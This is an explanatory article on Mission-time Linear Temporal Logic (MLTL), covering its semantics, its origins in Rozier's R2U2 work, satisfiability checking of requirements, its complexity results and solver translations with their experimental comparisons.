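# Kristin Yvonne Rozier and Mission-time LTL: the logic, its satisfiability problem and its use in R2U2

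## What Mission-time LTL says and where it came from

Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL) is a formal language for stating requirements with time limits on systems that run for a known, finite time, such as aircraft, spacecraft, rovers and robots. An engineer writes a requirement as a formula, and a program can check whether a given run of the system meets it. MLTL is a variant of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), a widely used language for statements about how facts change over time. Every temporal operator in MLTL has two whole numbers that mark the start and end of a window of time steps.

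Kristin Yvonne Rozier developed MLTL with colleagues and has promoted it since. She heads the Laboratory for Temporal Logic in Aerospace Engineering at Iowa State University and earlier spent 14 years as a research scientist at NASA, according to the university's *Kristin-Yvonne Rozier*. Her field is formal methods, which uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems, and she works on systems whose failure could kill people or end a mission.

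### Traces and the operators of LTL

The operator of a small drone with half an hour of battery life might want a guarantee that whenever the battery runs low, the drone starts to land within 30 seconds. This requirement involves two facts: low_battery, which is true whenever the charge is below some threshold, and landing, which is true whenever the drone is on its way down or on the ground. Logicians call such facts atomic propositions because the logic does not break them into anything smaller.

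A state is the set of atomic propositions that are true at one time step, and a trace is a sequence of states. If a drone starts with a healthy battery, its battery runs low one second later, and it begins to land a second after that, its trace is {}, {low_battery}, {low_battery, landing}. For a trace π, the first state is π[0], the number of states is |π| (here 3), and πᵢ is the trace from position i onward.

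Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a specification language in 1977, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). LTL traces never end. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and with temporal operators:

- X φ (Next): φ is true at the next step.
- ♦ φ (Eventually): φ is true now or at some later step.
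- □ φ (Globally): φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ (Until): ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- φ R ψ (Release): ψ stays true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or for ever if φ never is.

In LTL the drone's requirement comes out as □(low_battery → ♦ landing), which has no deadline in it. A drone that lands a week after the warning satisfies the formula, and nobody watching the drone can ever declare the requirement broken, since the landing might still come. The MLTL version is

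□[0,1800](low_battery → ♦[0,30] landing)

With one time step per second, this means that if the battery is low at any second from 0 to 1800, landing must be true at that second or within the next 30. The outer interval is relative to the start of the trace, and the inner one is relative to the second being checked.

### Grammar and truth conditions

Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, the journal version of their 2019 conference paper, build all formulas from this grammar:

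φ, ψ ::= true | false | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ | φ R[a,b] ψ

Here p is any atomic proposition, and a and b are whole numbers with 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The interval includes both ends. Open intervals are unnecessary because time moves in whole steps. For example, the open interval (1,3) contains only the number 2, so it can be written as [2,2].

The notation π ⊨ φ means that the trace π satisfies φ. An atomic proposition p holds on a trace if it is in the first state, π[0]. Negation and conjunction have their usual meaning. In the 2019 definition, Until has the following condition, and the other temporal operators follow from it:

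- **Until.** π ⊨ φ U[a,b] ψ if |π| > a and there is a position i in [a,b], with i < |π|, such that πᵢ ⊨ ψ and also πⱼ ⊨ φ for every j in [a,b] with j < i.
- **Eventually.** ♦[a,b] φ abbreviates true U[a,b] φ. It holds if πᵢ ⊨ φ for some i in [a,b] with i < |π|.
- **Globally.** □[a,b] φ abbreviates ¬♦[a,b] ¬φ. It holds if πᵢ ⊨ φ for every i in [a,b] with i < |π|.
- **Release.** φ R[a,b] ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ U[a,b] ¬ψ). Moving the negation inward gives: for every i in [a,b] with i < |π|, either πᵢ ⊨ ψ, or πⱼ ⊨ φ for some j in [a,b] with j < i.

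The inequality in the last line is strict, but *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic*, a documentation page for R2U2, the monitoring tool that Rozier's group builds, has j ≤ i instead. The two versions give different results for the formula p R[0,0] q on the one-state trace {p}. The formula is true with j ≤ i, because p holds at position 0, but false with j < i, because q fails at position 0 and no earlier position exists. Only the strict version makes Release the dual of Until, so the j ≤ i in the documentation is probably a mistake.

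Suppose the drone's low_battery becomes true at second 1200 and stays true, while landing becomes true at second 1225 and stays true. Before second 1200 the "if" part is false, so the implication holds at each of those seconds. At second 1200 the window for landing runs to second 1230, and landing becomes true within it, at 1225. From 1225 onward landing is already true, so the formula holds. If landing had first become true at second 1231, the check at second 1200 would have failed, and one failure makes the whole formula false.

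The formula can also fail in a less obvious way, if the drone breaks off its descent after second 1225 with the battery still low. A new obligation then arises at second 1226, and landing must be true again by second 1256. The operator may or may not have meant this by the English sentence. The last window opens at second 1800 and closes at second 1830, so the formula depends only on the first 1,831 states.

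MLTL has no Next operator, X, because a temporal operator with a window one step wide can replace it. Li and colleagues equate X φ with □[1,1] φ. *Mission-time LTL (MLTL) Formula Validation Via Regular Expressions*, by Elwing, Gamboa-Guzman and colleagues, equates it with both □[1,1] φ and ♦[1,1] φ. All of these agree except in the last state of a trace. That state has no next step at which φ could hold or fail, so ♦[1,1] φ is false there and □[1,1] φ is true. In *Formalizing MLTL in Isabelle/HOL*, Wang, Sloan and Kosaian (2025) confirmed that the two formulas are not equivalent using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. LTLf, which is LTL interpreted over finite traces, has an ordinary Next that is always false in the last state, like ♦[1,1], and a "weak Next" that is always true there, like □[1,1]. ♦[1,1] is therefore the closer replacement for X.

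Li and colleagues express the bounds in generic time units, which an engineer resolves to seconds, clock ticks or whatever the system's basic time step is. If the drone's computer samples its sensors ten times a second, the requirement becomes □[0,18000](low_battery → ♦[0,300] landing), with the same structure and larger numbers. A design model with coarse time steps and a monitor on a fast chip can therefore share one requirement. Somebody has to record the unit separately, because 30 in the formula could mean seconds or ticks. A formula also assumes one time step for all its signals. Hariharan, Kempa and colleagues set out to lift this restriction in *MLTL Multi-type (MLTLM)* for systems that combine signals of different types.

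### How MLTL differs from its relatives

LTLf puts no intervals on its operators, so □ means "until the trace ends". MLTL sets a deadline with two numbers, as in ♦[0,30] landing. LTLf can express the same deadline, but it needs thirty nested Nexts, in the form landing ∨ X(landing ∨ X(landing ∨ …)).

Time intervals on temporal operators predate MLTL and are the defining feature of Metric Temporal Logic (MTL). *MightyPPL* (2026) gives a typical MTL example, in which every request gets an acknowledgement after exactly 5 seconds, written □(req → ♦[5,5] ack). MLTL allows the interval [5,5] but also requires a bound on the outer □, which has none here. Metric Interval Temporal Logic, a relative of MTL, by contrast rules out single-point intervals such as [5,5].

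Until also means something different in MLTL than in MTL, even when both logics use natural numbers for time. In MTL, φ U[a,b] ψ requires φ to be true from position 0 until ψ becomes true inside the interval, whereas MLTL requires φ to be true only from position a. Suppose the drone must hover until it receives clearance, which has to arrive between second 10 and second 60. The formula is hover U[10,60] clearance. If clearance comes at second 25, MTL requires the drone to hover in every second from 0 to 24, while MLTL requires it only from 10 to 24, which leaves the drone ten seconds to reach its position.

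Each logic can express the other's Until, and Li and colleagues give both translations:

- The MTL formula φ U[a,b] ψ becomes □[0,a−1] φ ∧ (φ U[a,b] ψ) in MLTL. The added conjunct covers the stretch before the window opens. When a = 0 there is no such stretch, and the conjunct drops out.
- The MLTL formula φ U[a,b] ψ becomes ♦[a,a](φ U[0,b−a] ψ) in MTL. The operator ♦[a,a] moves the starting point to position a, after which the two readings of Until coincide.

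MLTL thus loses no expressive power compared with MTL with bounded intervals on finite traces. Li and colleagues say they made the change because their reading is more user-friendly for people who write specifications, but they report no experiment with such people. The argument is still plausible, since an engineer who attaches the window [10,60] to a requirement probably expects the requirement not to apply at second 3.

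Signal Temporal Logic (STL) also differs from MLTL in that its atomic statements are inequalities over real-valued measurements such as water flow. In *STLSat*, Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), who are not part of Rozier's group, treat MLTL as the part of bounded, discrete-time STL that has only true-or-false signals, apart from its different Until. Their STL Until is even stricter than MTL's, because φ must still be true when ψ becomes true. They too give translations in both directions. An STL solver can detect that x ≥ 0 and x < 0 exclude each other, whereas MLTL represents them as independent propositions p and q, so the user must add a constraint to keep both from being true together.

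### Traces shorter than the interval

Missions can end early and recordings can break off, so the logic's definition has to cover traces that stop before an interval does, sometimes with surprising results.

The formula □[3,5] false requires "false" to hold at steps 3, 4 and 5, but it is true on a trace with a single state. Under the 2019 definition, Globally applies only to positions i in [3,5] that are within the trace, and a single-state trace has none because i must be less than 1. On any trace of four or more states, position 3 exists and "false" fails there, so the formula is false.

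Published definitions disagree on whether □[0,1] p is true on the one-state trace {p}. The 2019 definition considers only positions below |π| = 1. That leaves position 0, where p is true, so the formula is true. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a later definition that omits the condition i < |π|. Under this definition, □[a,b] φ holds if |π| ≤ a, or if φ holds on πᵢ for every i in [a,b]. Here |π| = 1 and a = 0, so the first condition fails and p must hold at both positions. It holds at position 0, but at position 1 the remaining trace is empty, and an atomic proposition is never true on an empty trace, so the formula is false.

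The same omission affects Eventually. Wang and colleagues prove that ♦[0,2] ¬p is true on {p}, because the trace is empty at position 1, so p is not true there and ¬p is. The formula is false under the 2019 definition, which counts only position 0. Under the later definition, the result can therefore depend on whether an engineer writes a requirement positively or negatively. For example, on a trace that stops after ten minutes with the battery still full, □[0,1800] battery_ok is false, but □[0,1800] ¬low_battery is true.

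Kosaian and colleagues took their truth conditions from Elwing and colleagues, whose tool describes only traces long enough to reach the end of every interval in the formula. On such traces the condition i < |π| excludes nothing, so the two definitions always agree. They can disagree on shorter traces, which will affect a program that compares results from different MLTL tools.

Both definitions give the same verdict on the drone's requirement, but its operator may not want that verdict. If the recording stops at second 1790, ten seconds after the battery ran low and before the drone has landed, the formula is false even though 20 of the permitted 30 seconds remained. R2U2 therefore withholds its verdict during a mission until no later state can change it.

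### From the 2014 paper to the name MLTL

The logic came out of work on monitoring aircraft in flight. In 2014 Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann published the design of a unit that checks temporal formulas against live sensor readings, and tried it on flight data from the Swift, an unmanned NASA aircraft. Their abstract describes two real-time versions of LTL, both of which the unit could monitor, but does not mention MLTL.

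A later overview of the tool makes it clearer what those two were. In *R2U2*, Rozier and Schumann (2017) list MTL and Mission-time LTL as separate logics and say they translate LTL formulas into "Mission Time LTL", citing the 2014 work. The name apparently had a narrower sense then, and meant an ordinary LTL formula with each temporal operator bounded by the length of the mission. In that sense □(low_battery → ♦ landing) would become □[0,1800](low_battery → ♦[0,1800] landing), and a 30-second deadline would have been expressed in MTL.

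*MLTL Benchmark Generation via Formula Progression* (2018), by Jianwen Li and Rozier, uses the abbreviation MLTL for LTL with integer time bounds in general. The Runtime Verification Benchmark Competition adopted MLTL as its official logic the same year. The 2019 paper by Li, Vardi and Rozier then presented MLTL as a generalization of several earlier bounded versions of LTL. Later authors who date MLTL to 2014 are right about its ancestry, but the name now covers more than it did then.

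### The case for the logic, and its price

On 8 March 2024, Rozier gave a talk at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam, *On the Effectiveness of Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL) in AI Applications*. In the abstract published by ILLC, she argues that MLTL strikes the best balance between expressing a wide range of realistic requirements and letting people write general formulas that are easy to validate against what the author intended.

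Elwing and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers often write critical requirements as timelines. A bounded interval can express a mark on a timeline almost directly, in a notation that anyone who reads LTL can follow. Finite traces also suit this work. Li and colleagues observe that the length of a mission is usually known beforehand, as with the half-hour battery life of a drone, and can serve as the default bound wherever a requirement has no other. Because the bounds have no units, specifications can be reused across platforms.

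Kosaian and colleagues report, as evidence of demand, that the team behind the Vehicle System Manager of NASA's Lunar Gateway, a planned space station orbiting the Moon, chose MLTL after an extensive survey of verification tools and their languages. A choice by engineers building a real system is stronger evidence than the talk's description of MLTL as "arguably the most-used variation of MTL", since the abstract includes no count to support it. Zamponi and colleagues, who are outside Rozier's circle, instead call STL the de facto standard for requirements on systems that join software to physical machinery, and introduce MLTL as its close relative.

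MLTL cannot express requirements that have no time limit. LTL can express that a pump never stops, or that a server eventually answers every request, but no MLTL formula is equivalent to either. Each MLTL formula has a last position that can affect it, 1,830 in the drone's case, and two traces that agree up to that position get the same verdict. The LTL formula □p has no such position, because p may fail for the first time at any step. This limitation matters little for a drone whose battery is flat after half an hour, but it matters more when a mission runs longer than planned. If the operator fits a larger battery and the flight runs to 2,400 seconds, a battery warning at second 2,000 falls outside □[0,1800], and the drone can ignore it without violating the formula.

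## Why requirements are checked for satisfiability, and how hard that is

If the drone's operator fits a larger battery and forgets to lengthen □[0,1800], the mistake is in the requirement, and checking the drone against that requirement will not reveal it. Rozier (2016) argues in *Specification* that getting the requirements right is the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

Her evidence comes from two studies of an automated air traffic control system. Both used a model checker, a program that tests whether every behaviour of a system model satisfies a formula and returns a counterexample if not. In the first study, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs and the computer spent under 10 hours checking them. The second study compared many possible designs. Preparing its inputs took over 1,000 person-hours and produced 1,620 pairs of a model and a set of formulas.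 Each pair took about five minutes to check, or about 135 hours in all.

The inputs include the system models, so these figures do not isolate the cost of writing formulas. Rozier singles out the formulas because programs may eventually build the models through synthesis, which constructs a system that satisfies a given formula. Somebody still has to get that formula right. Mistakes also cost more to fix the longer they last. Rozier cites estimates that 70% of faults enter a system in the early design phases, where engineers find only 3.5% of them, and that removing a fault during final acceptance or operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

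### The three checks

Specification debugging means looking for mistakes in the requirements before checking a system against them. Rozier first worked on it for LTL, with Moshe Vardi of Rice University. Their paper *LTL satisfiability checking* (2007) starts from two kinds of formula that make a model checker's answer useless. A valid formula is true on every trace, so the checker reports success whatever the system does. An unsatisfiable formula is true on no trace, so the checker reports failure however much engineers fix the system.

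A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so one program that decides satisfiability can detect both mistakes. This gives three checks:

- Each requirement φ must be satisfiable.
- Its negation ¬φ must be satisfiable.
- The conjunction of all requirements must be satisfiable, because requirements that are fine one by one can still contradict each other.

For n requirements that makes 2n + 1 runs of the program.

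A typo can produce a valid formula, meaning one that every trace satisfies. Suppose the drone's engineer writes □[0,1800](low_battery → ♦[0,30] low_battery). This formula is valid because the inner window includes the current second. Rozier and Vardi give the LTL counterpart, □(b₁ → ♦b₂) where b₁ and b₂ are logically equivalent, and note that the vacuity checkers of the time missed it. Vacuity checking looks for parts of a formula that don't affect the result on a particular model. For example, it would flag "a grant eventually follows every request" in a model with no requests.

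Satisfiability checking has also caught a real error. Rozier (2018), in *MAX-SAT for Temporal Logics*, describes a requirement that every alert from TSAFE is eventually resolved. TSAFE is a component that can take control in the last three minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. The model checker also had a fairness constraint, which restricts it to runs where some condition keeps recurring. Here the condition was that no TSAFE alert is active. Every alert goes away in such runs, so the requirement could not fail. The corrected constraint assumes only that an alert does not stay in the after-threshold stage for ever.

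Contradictions can be hard to see even between two short requirements. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, take this pair from a railroad system, where a is an angle:

□[3,50] ♦[5,20] (a ≥ 80)

□[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → □[20,40] (a < 60))

The first requirement, applied at step 5, means that the angle must reach 80 at some step s between 10 and 25. The second requirement means that the angle must then stay below 60 from step s+20 to step s+40. But the first requirement also applies at step s+15, so the angle must be at least 80 at some step between s+20 and s+35.

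When a conjunction of requirements is unsatisfiable, the engineer needs to know which requirements conflict. The solver by Zamponi and colleagues can return a conflicting subset. Given three requirements for a crop-irrigation controller, it found in under a second that two of them conflict. Rozier raised the related question of how many requirements an engineer can keep when they cannot all be satisfied together, and in 2018 listed an efficient method for answering it in MLTL as an open problem.

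These checks are reliable only if the program that runs them is correct. Rozier and Vardi used existing model checkers to test whether LTL formulas are satisfiable. For a formula φ, they checked whether a universal model, which contains every possible trace, satisfies ¬φ. Any counterexample is a trace on which φ is true, so φ is satisfiable exactly when the checker finds one. They tested eleven algorithms for translating LTL into automata, from nine research tools, and found that the tools often gave wrong results on large formulas without warning. Such errors still occur. Zamponi and colleagues found that the tool of Melani and colleagues, which two members of Zamponi's group had helped to build, accepts some unsatisfiable formulas.

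### Formulas with no model behind them

A model checker compares the formula with a model of the system, so an engineer who investigates a strange counterexample may notice that the formula is wrong. Runtime verification, which checks a formula against a system while it runs, has no such model, and neither does synthesis. Li and colleagues point out that both depend entirely on the formula. If the formula is wrong, a synthesis tool builds the mistake into the system, and a monitor can raise a false alarm. In their example, a false alarm aborts a Mars mission that was going well.

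Engineers would probably notice an unsatisfiable formula in the first test, because the monitor would report a violation on every run. A valid formula is more dangerous because the monitor reports on every run that the requirement holds, which is what the engineers hope to see.

### What the checks can miss

Suppose a second engineer worries that a drone that descends at once might come down on a crowd, and adds a requirement that it stay up for a minute after any battery warning. The specification is now:

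□[0,1800](low_battery → ♦[0,30] landing)

□[0,1800](low_battery → □[0,60] ¬landing)

All five runs succeed, because each formula, each negation and the conjunction are satisfiable. But the two requirements conflict if the battery is low at any second up to 1800, because landing must then become true within 30 seconds and also stay false for 60. Only traces on which the battery is never low in that period satisfy both requirements, which are meant to cover what happens when it is low.

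Adding a third formula, ♦[0,1800] low_battery, exposes the conflict, because the three together are unsatisfiable. Zamponi and colleagues use the general principle that a set of requirements implies ψ exactly when the set together with ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. Here the solver has proved that the two requirements imply □[0,1800] ¬low_battery, which neither engineer meant. The same test finds requirements that are redundant because the others already imply them. An engineer can catch conflicts like the drone's by repeating the conjunction check for each "if … then" requirement, adding a formula that forces the "if" part to occur.

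Rozier also describes a stronger test, realizability, which asks whether some system could meet the requirements whatever its environment does. The drone's two requirements fail this test because the controller cannot stop a battery from draining. For LTL, checking realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, which makes it even harder than checking satisfiability.

Satisfiability checking can also miss a contradiction if it allows short traces. The formulas □[10,20] hover and □[10,20] ¬hover contradict each other on any full-length mission, but their conjunction is satisfiable because a trace of ten states or fewer has no position 10 at which either could fail. Adding ♦[20,20] true to the conjunction exposes the contradiction, since this formula holds only on traces with at least 21 states. Checks of this kind can't detect a plausible wrong number. A requirement mistyped as ♦[0,300] landing instead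 of ♦[0,30] landing passes all three checks.

### Why MLTL satisfiability is in NEXPTIME

Complexity theory measures the time or memory a problem needs against the length of its input, here the number of characters in the formula. A problem is in PSPACE if a machine can solve it using memory polynomial in that length, however long it takes. A problem is in NEXPTIME if every "yes" answer has evidence that a machine can check in exponential time. Every PSPACE problem is also in NEXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class has an efficient translation into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

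Li and colleagues proved that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for MLTL and PSPACE-complete for MLTL0, the part of MLTL in which every interval starts at 0. To show that the full problem is in NEXPTIME, they first rewrite an MLTL formula φ into LTLf, using only ¬, ∧ and Until as the starting operators. Each Until unfolds one time step at a time:

- If a > 0, ξ U[a,b] ψ becomes X(ξ U[a−1,b−1] ψ).
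- If a = 0 and b > 0, it becomes ψ ∨ (ξ ∧ X(ξ U[0,b−1] ψ)).
- If a = b = 0, it becomes ψ.

The rewriting continues inside ξ and ψ, and it must end because the bounds keep shrinking. For example, p U[1,3] q becomes X(q ∨ (p ∧ X(q ∨ (p ∧ X q)))).

Let K be the largest number in any interval of φ, and let cl(φ) be the set of φ's subformulas. Unfolding an Until produces at most about K versions of it, so the LTLf formula has size O(K·|cl(φ)|). This size counts a repeated subformula only once. Written out in full, the drone's requirement would contain 1,801 copies of the unfolded deadline.

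The next step bounds the length of the trace. Each X moves the evaluation forward by one state, so a formula with X operators nested d deep cannot depend on anything after position d. If a longer trace satisfies the formula, the first d+1 states of that trace also satisfy it. Hence a satisfiable φ has a satisfying trace of at most K·|cl(φ)| states. The drone's requirement has eight subformulas in this restricted form, which gives a bound of 1,800 × 8 = 14,400 states. Melani and colleagues use a tighter measure that adds the upper bounds along each chain of nested operators and takes the largest sum. For the drone, that sum is 1,800 + 30 = 1,830, which gives a bound of 1,831 states, counting position 0.

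The machine then guesses a trace within the bound and evaluates φ on it, working from the innermost subformulas outward. For each subformula and position, it checks at most about K later positions, so the time is polynomial in K and |cl(φ)|. Guessing is a theoretical device rather than a practical method. The drone's requirement has two propositions, so there are 2^3662 possible traces of 1,831 states, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

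The time becomes exponential because engineers write bounds in decimal notation, where one extra digit multiplies K by about ten. When the drone's sensors sample ten times a second, the bound 1800 becomes 18000, which is only one character longer but makes the trace ten times as long. If engineers had to write 1800 as 1,800 strokes, the same guess-and-check procedure would take polynomial time in the length of the formula, and the problem would be in the much smaller class NP. *Bounded Variability of Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) accordingly describes MTL over discrete time as essentially an exponentially more compact version of LTL.

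### Why no method can avoid the exponential cost

Li and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in NEXPTIME by encoding the computations of a Turing machine as traces. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol per step. A nondeterministic machine may have several permitted moves at a step, and it accepts if at least one sequence of moves leads to an accepting state.

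If such a machine M runs for 2^k steps, the run has 2^k snapshots of the tape. Each snapshot has 2^k cells, because the head can reach at most that many. Laid end to end, the snapshots form a trace of 4^k states, one per cell. In each state, propositions record the cell's symbol and whether the head is there.

The formula must force each snapshot to follow from the one before by M's rules. A cell's contents depend only on the same cell and its two neighbours one snapshot earlier, which lie about 2^k states back in the trace. Linking them in LTL would take 2^k nested Nexts, but MLTL can write the distance as a number, as in ♦[2^k,2^k]. For k = 20 that is ♦[1048576,1048576], with seven digits in each bound, while the run fills over a trillion states. The formula's length therefore grows only in proportion to k, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when M accepts. A polynomial-time satisfiability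 checker would solve every NEXPTIME problem in polynomial time, which a classical theorem rules out.

Li and colleagues only outline this formula. Pandya and Shah write out a similar one, for a related logic with bounded intervals, in *The Unary Fragments of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2013). They start from the puzzle of filling a 2^n by 2^n grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. If a trace lists the rows one after another with a separator between them, each tile is 2^n+1 positions from its neighbour in the next row. If only tiles b and c may be next to a in that direction, the rule in MLTL would be □[0,m](a → ♦[2^n+1,2^n+1](b ∨ c)), where m is the last position before the final row.

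### Why MLTL0 needs less memory

Every interval in the drone's requirement starts at 0, so it belongs to MLTL0, which Li and colleagues say is more common in practice. Its lower complexity depends on a short lemma. When a < b, the formula ξ U[0,a] ψ implies ξ U[0,b] ψ, because if ψ holds within a steps, with ξ true until then, it also holds within b steps. Requiring both formulas is therefore the same as requiring ξ U[0,a] ψ alone. For Release, and so for Globally, the formula with the larger interval implies the one with the smaller, so requiring both is the same as requiring the one with the larger interval.

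This saves memory. Suppose a checker builds a trace one state at a time and keeps a list of the formulas it still has to satisfy. The battery is low at seconds 1200 and 1201, and the drone has not begun to land. At second 1201 the list contains ♦[0,29] landing, left over from the first warning, and ♦[0,30] landing, from the second. By the lemma, the checker can drop the second entry. However many warnings follow, it needs only one countdown for this subformula.

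If the deadline were ♦[20,30] landing, the list at second 1201 would contain ♦[19,29] landing and ♦[20,30] landing. A brief landing at second 1220 would satisfy only the first, so the checker must keep both. In general, such a list can grow to about K entries, which is exponential in the length of the formula. In MLTL0, the checker needs at most |cl(φ)| countdowns, each with no more digits than K, so they fit in polynomial memory.

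Li and colleagues also show that MLTL0 satisfiability is PSPACE-hard. They reduce from the satisfiability of LTLf formulas without Next, which is PSPACE-complete. The reduction replaces each U in a formula φ with U[0,N], where N = 2^|φ|. This bound is large enough because every satisfiable formula φ of this kind has a satisfying trace shorter than N.

The printed proof has a gap, because its translation from LTLf can turn an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one. For example, the LTLf formula □♦p ∧ □♦¬p is unsatisfiable because the last state would need both p and ¬p, but its translation, □[0,N]♦[0,N] p ∧ □[0,N]♦[0,N] ¬p, is true on a trace of 2N+1 states that alternates between p and ¬p. The theorem still holds, because adding a new proposition that marks the end of the LTLf trace repairs the proof. This proposition must become true within N steps and stay true, and each Until must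 reach its goal before the proposition becomes true.

### What the worst case leaves out

Both results describe how the computation needed grows for the hardest formulas of each length. The formulas in the NEXPTIME proof simulate computers, and few requirements documents contain similar ones. A large interval alone does not make a formula hard. For example, □[0,1000000] p is true on the one-state trace {p}, so a checker that tries short traces first finishes immediately.

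MLTL0 satisfiability may still be hard to check in practice, despite its lower complexity class. LTL satisfiability is also PSPACE-complete, and Rozier reports that many tools could not handle LTL formulas describing an 8-bit binary counter. The way a tool encodes the problem can matter more than the problem's complexity class. Rozier also reports that the 30 encodings Rozier and Vardi (2011) designed for LTL were up to exponentially faster than earlier methods, although the complexity class was the same.

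## Translating formulas for existing solvers, and the measured results

When Li and colleagues began working on MLTL satisfiability, they knew of no program that could decide it. The model checker nuXmv accepted whole-number bounds on □ and ♦, but not on Until or Release. The solver zot handled MTL over whole-number time, but only on infinite traces. Li and colleagues wrote MLTLconverter, a C++ program that translates an MLTL formula into the input of existing tools. It offers four translations, and each result is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is.

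### Unfolding into LTLf and LTL

The translation to LTLf uses the unfolding from the complexity proof to replace every interval with nested Next operators. The LTLf solver aaltaf then looks for a finite trace that satisfies the translated formula.

The translation to LTL adds a step, because LTL traces never end. A new proposition, Tail, marks where the finite trace stops inside the infinite one. The translation adds ♦ Tail to the formula and replaces every X ψ with ¬Tail ∧ X ψ, so that no requirement can be postponed past the end of the finite trace. For example, ♦[0,1] p unfolds to p ∨ X p in LTLf and becomes ♦ Tail ∧ (p ∨ (¬Tail ∧ X p)) in LTL. If the LTL solver, aalta, finds a satisfying infinite trace, the part up to the first Tail satisfies the MLTL formula.

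Both translations duplicate subformulas. For example, in ♦[0,10] a ∧ ♦[1,11] a, the second conjunct is the first shifted by one step, but the unfolded ♦[0,10] a appears twice in the output.

### A system that keeps track of postponed obligations

The third translation avoids this repetition by producing a model in SMV, the input language of nuXmv. An SMV file describes a system by its variables, a condition on the first state, and a rule for which states can follow a given state. Here the system builds a trace and tracks what the formula still requires.

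The formula ♦[0,2] p is true now if p is true now, or if ♦[0,1] p is true at the next step. The model has a variable x₁ for the postponed obligation ♦[0,1] p, and a variable x₀ for ♦[0,0] p, which is the same as p. It also has variables for p and Tail. The rules are:

- In the first state, p ∨ x₁ is true.
- x₁ is true exactly when Tail is false and p ∨ x₀ is true in the next state.
- x₀ is true exactly when Tail is false and p is true in the next state.

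No obligation can be outstanding in a state where Tail is true, so a run that reaches Tail has met every obligation. MLTLconverter adds the property □ ¬Tail, meaning that Tail never becomes true, and nuXmv checks it. If the property fails, the counterexample is a run that reaches Tail, and its states up to that point form a satisfying trace. If the property holds, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Each postponed obligation has one variable, however often the formula uses it. The drone's requirement needs 1,830 variables, 1,800 for the outer interval and 30 for the inner one. The model is therefore far smaller than an LTLf formula with 1,801 copies of the deadline, but it still grows with the bounds. If the drone samples its sensors ten times a second, the requirement needs 18,300 variables.

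Li and colleagues ran nuXmv with two search methods. Bounded model checking (BMC) looks for counterexamples of increasing length, up to a limit that they set to K·|cl(φ)|, the bound on trace length from the complexity proof. KLIVE tries to prove that a condition can recur at most k times, for increasing k. They chose KLIVE because it had performed best in an earlier evaluation of LTL satisfiability checking.

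For MLTL0 formulas, they also tried a heuristic based on the lemma that meeting a shorter deadline implies meeting a longer one. They added this implication to the model as a constraint for every pair of neighbouring deadlines, hoping to reduce the number of combinations nuXmv had to explore.

### First-order logic and Z3

The fourth translation produces input for Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether logical constraints over integers, functions and arrays can be met. For each proposition p, it declares an unknown function f_p from time steps to truth values. Finding a satisfying trace then means finding suitable functions. Let T(φ, k) mean that φ is true at step k of a trace with n states. The rules are:

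- T(p, k) requires that k < n and that f_p(k) is true.
- T(¬ξ, k) requires that k < n and that T(ξ, k) is false.
- T(ξ ∧ ψ, k) requires both T(ξ, k) and T(ψ, k).
- T(ξ U[a,b] ψ, k) requires a step i from k+a to k+b with T(ψ, i), such that T(ξ, j) is true for every j from k+a up to i−1. In symbols, the first part begins with ∃i and the second with ∀j.

The quantifiers ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". The MLTL formula φ is satisfiable exactly when some choice of n and the functions makes T(φ, 0) true.

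The rule for Until is almost a copy of its definition. The bounds a and b appear only as numbers in inequalities, so changing 1800 to 18000 makes the input one digit longer. Z3 can handle "some i between 0 and 18000" without a separate variable for each value.

Li and colleagues also tried unfolding the quantifiers. In preliminary tests, the resulting formulas became too large to read, and Z3 seemed slower on them as the bounds grew. They suspect that optimizations inside Z3 favour the version with quantifiers.

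Their worked example is ♦[0,10001] ¬p ∧ □[0,10000] p. The first conjunct requires p to be false at some step from 0 to 10001, and the second requires p to be true at every step from 0 to 10000. So p must be false at step 10001, and a satisfying trace needs at least 10,002 states. If the first interval ended at 10000 instead, the conjuncts would contradict each other and the formula would be unsatisfiable.

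The SMV model for this example needs 10,001 variables for postponed obligations. In the first-order version, a solver can take the unknown step i at which p is false and apply the "for every" condition to it. Since p is true at every step up to 10,000, i must be greater than 10,000, and since i can be at most 10,001, it must be 10,001.

The code that Li and colleagues print for this example leaves out the trace length n. The answer is the same here, but it can differ when a formula is true only on short traces. For instance, a one-state trace satisfies □[3,5] false, but without n every step exists and the formula is unsatisfiable. An engineer debugging requirements for a full-length mission may well prefer that answer, but it doesn't follow the 2019 definition. The general code for Until also has a misprint, i ≥ b+k instead of i ≤ b+k, but the worked example has the correct inequality.

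### The experiments of 2019 and 2022

Li and colleagues compared the translations on a computing cluster at Rice University. Each run was limited to one processor, 8 GB of memory and one hour, and they counted a crash or a timeout as a full hour. They used four sets of formulas, the last added in the 2022 journal version.

| Formulas | Number | Largest bound allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MLTL | 10,000 | 100 | nuXmv with KLIVE was fastest |
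| NASA and Boeing requirements with random intervals | 63 in each of three groups | 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 | Z3 was far ahead; nuXmv could not handle the large models |
| Random MLTL0 | 500 | 100 | The MLTL0 heuristic did not help |
| Unsatisfiable conjunctions | 800 | 50, 100 or 500 | Z3 was best overall; KLIVE was best below 100 |

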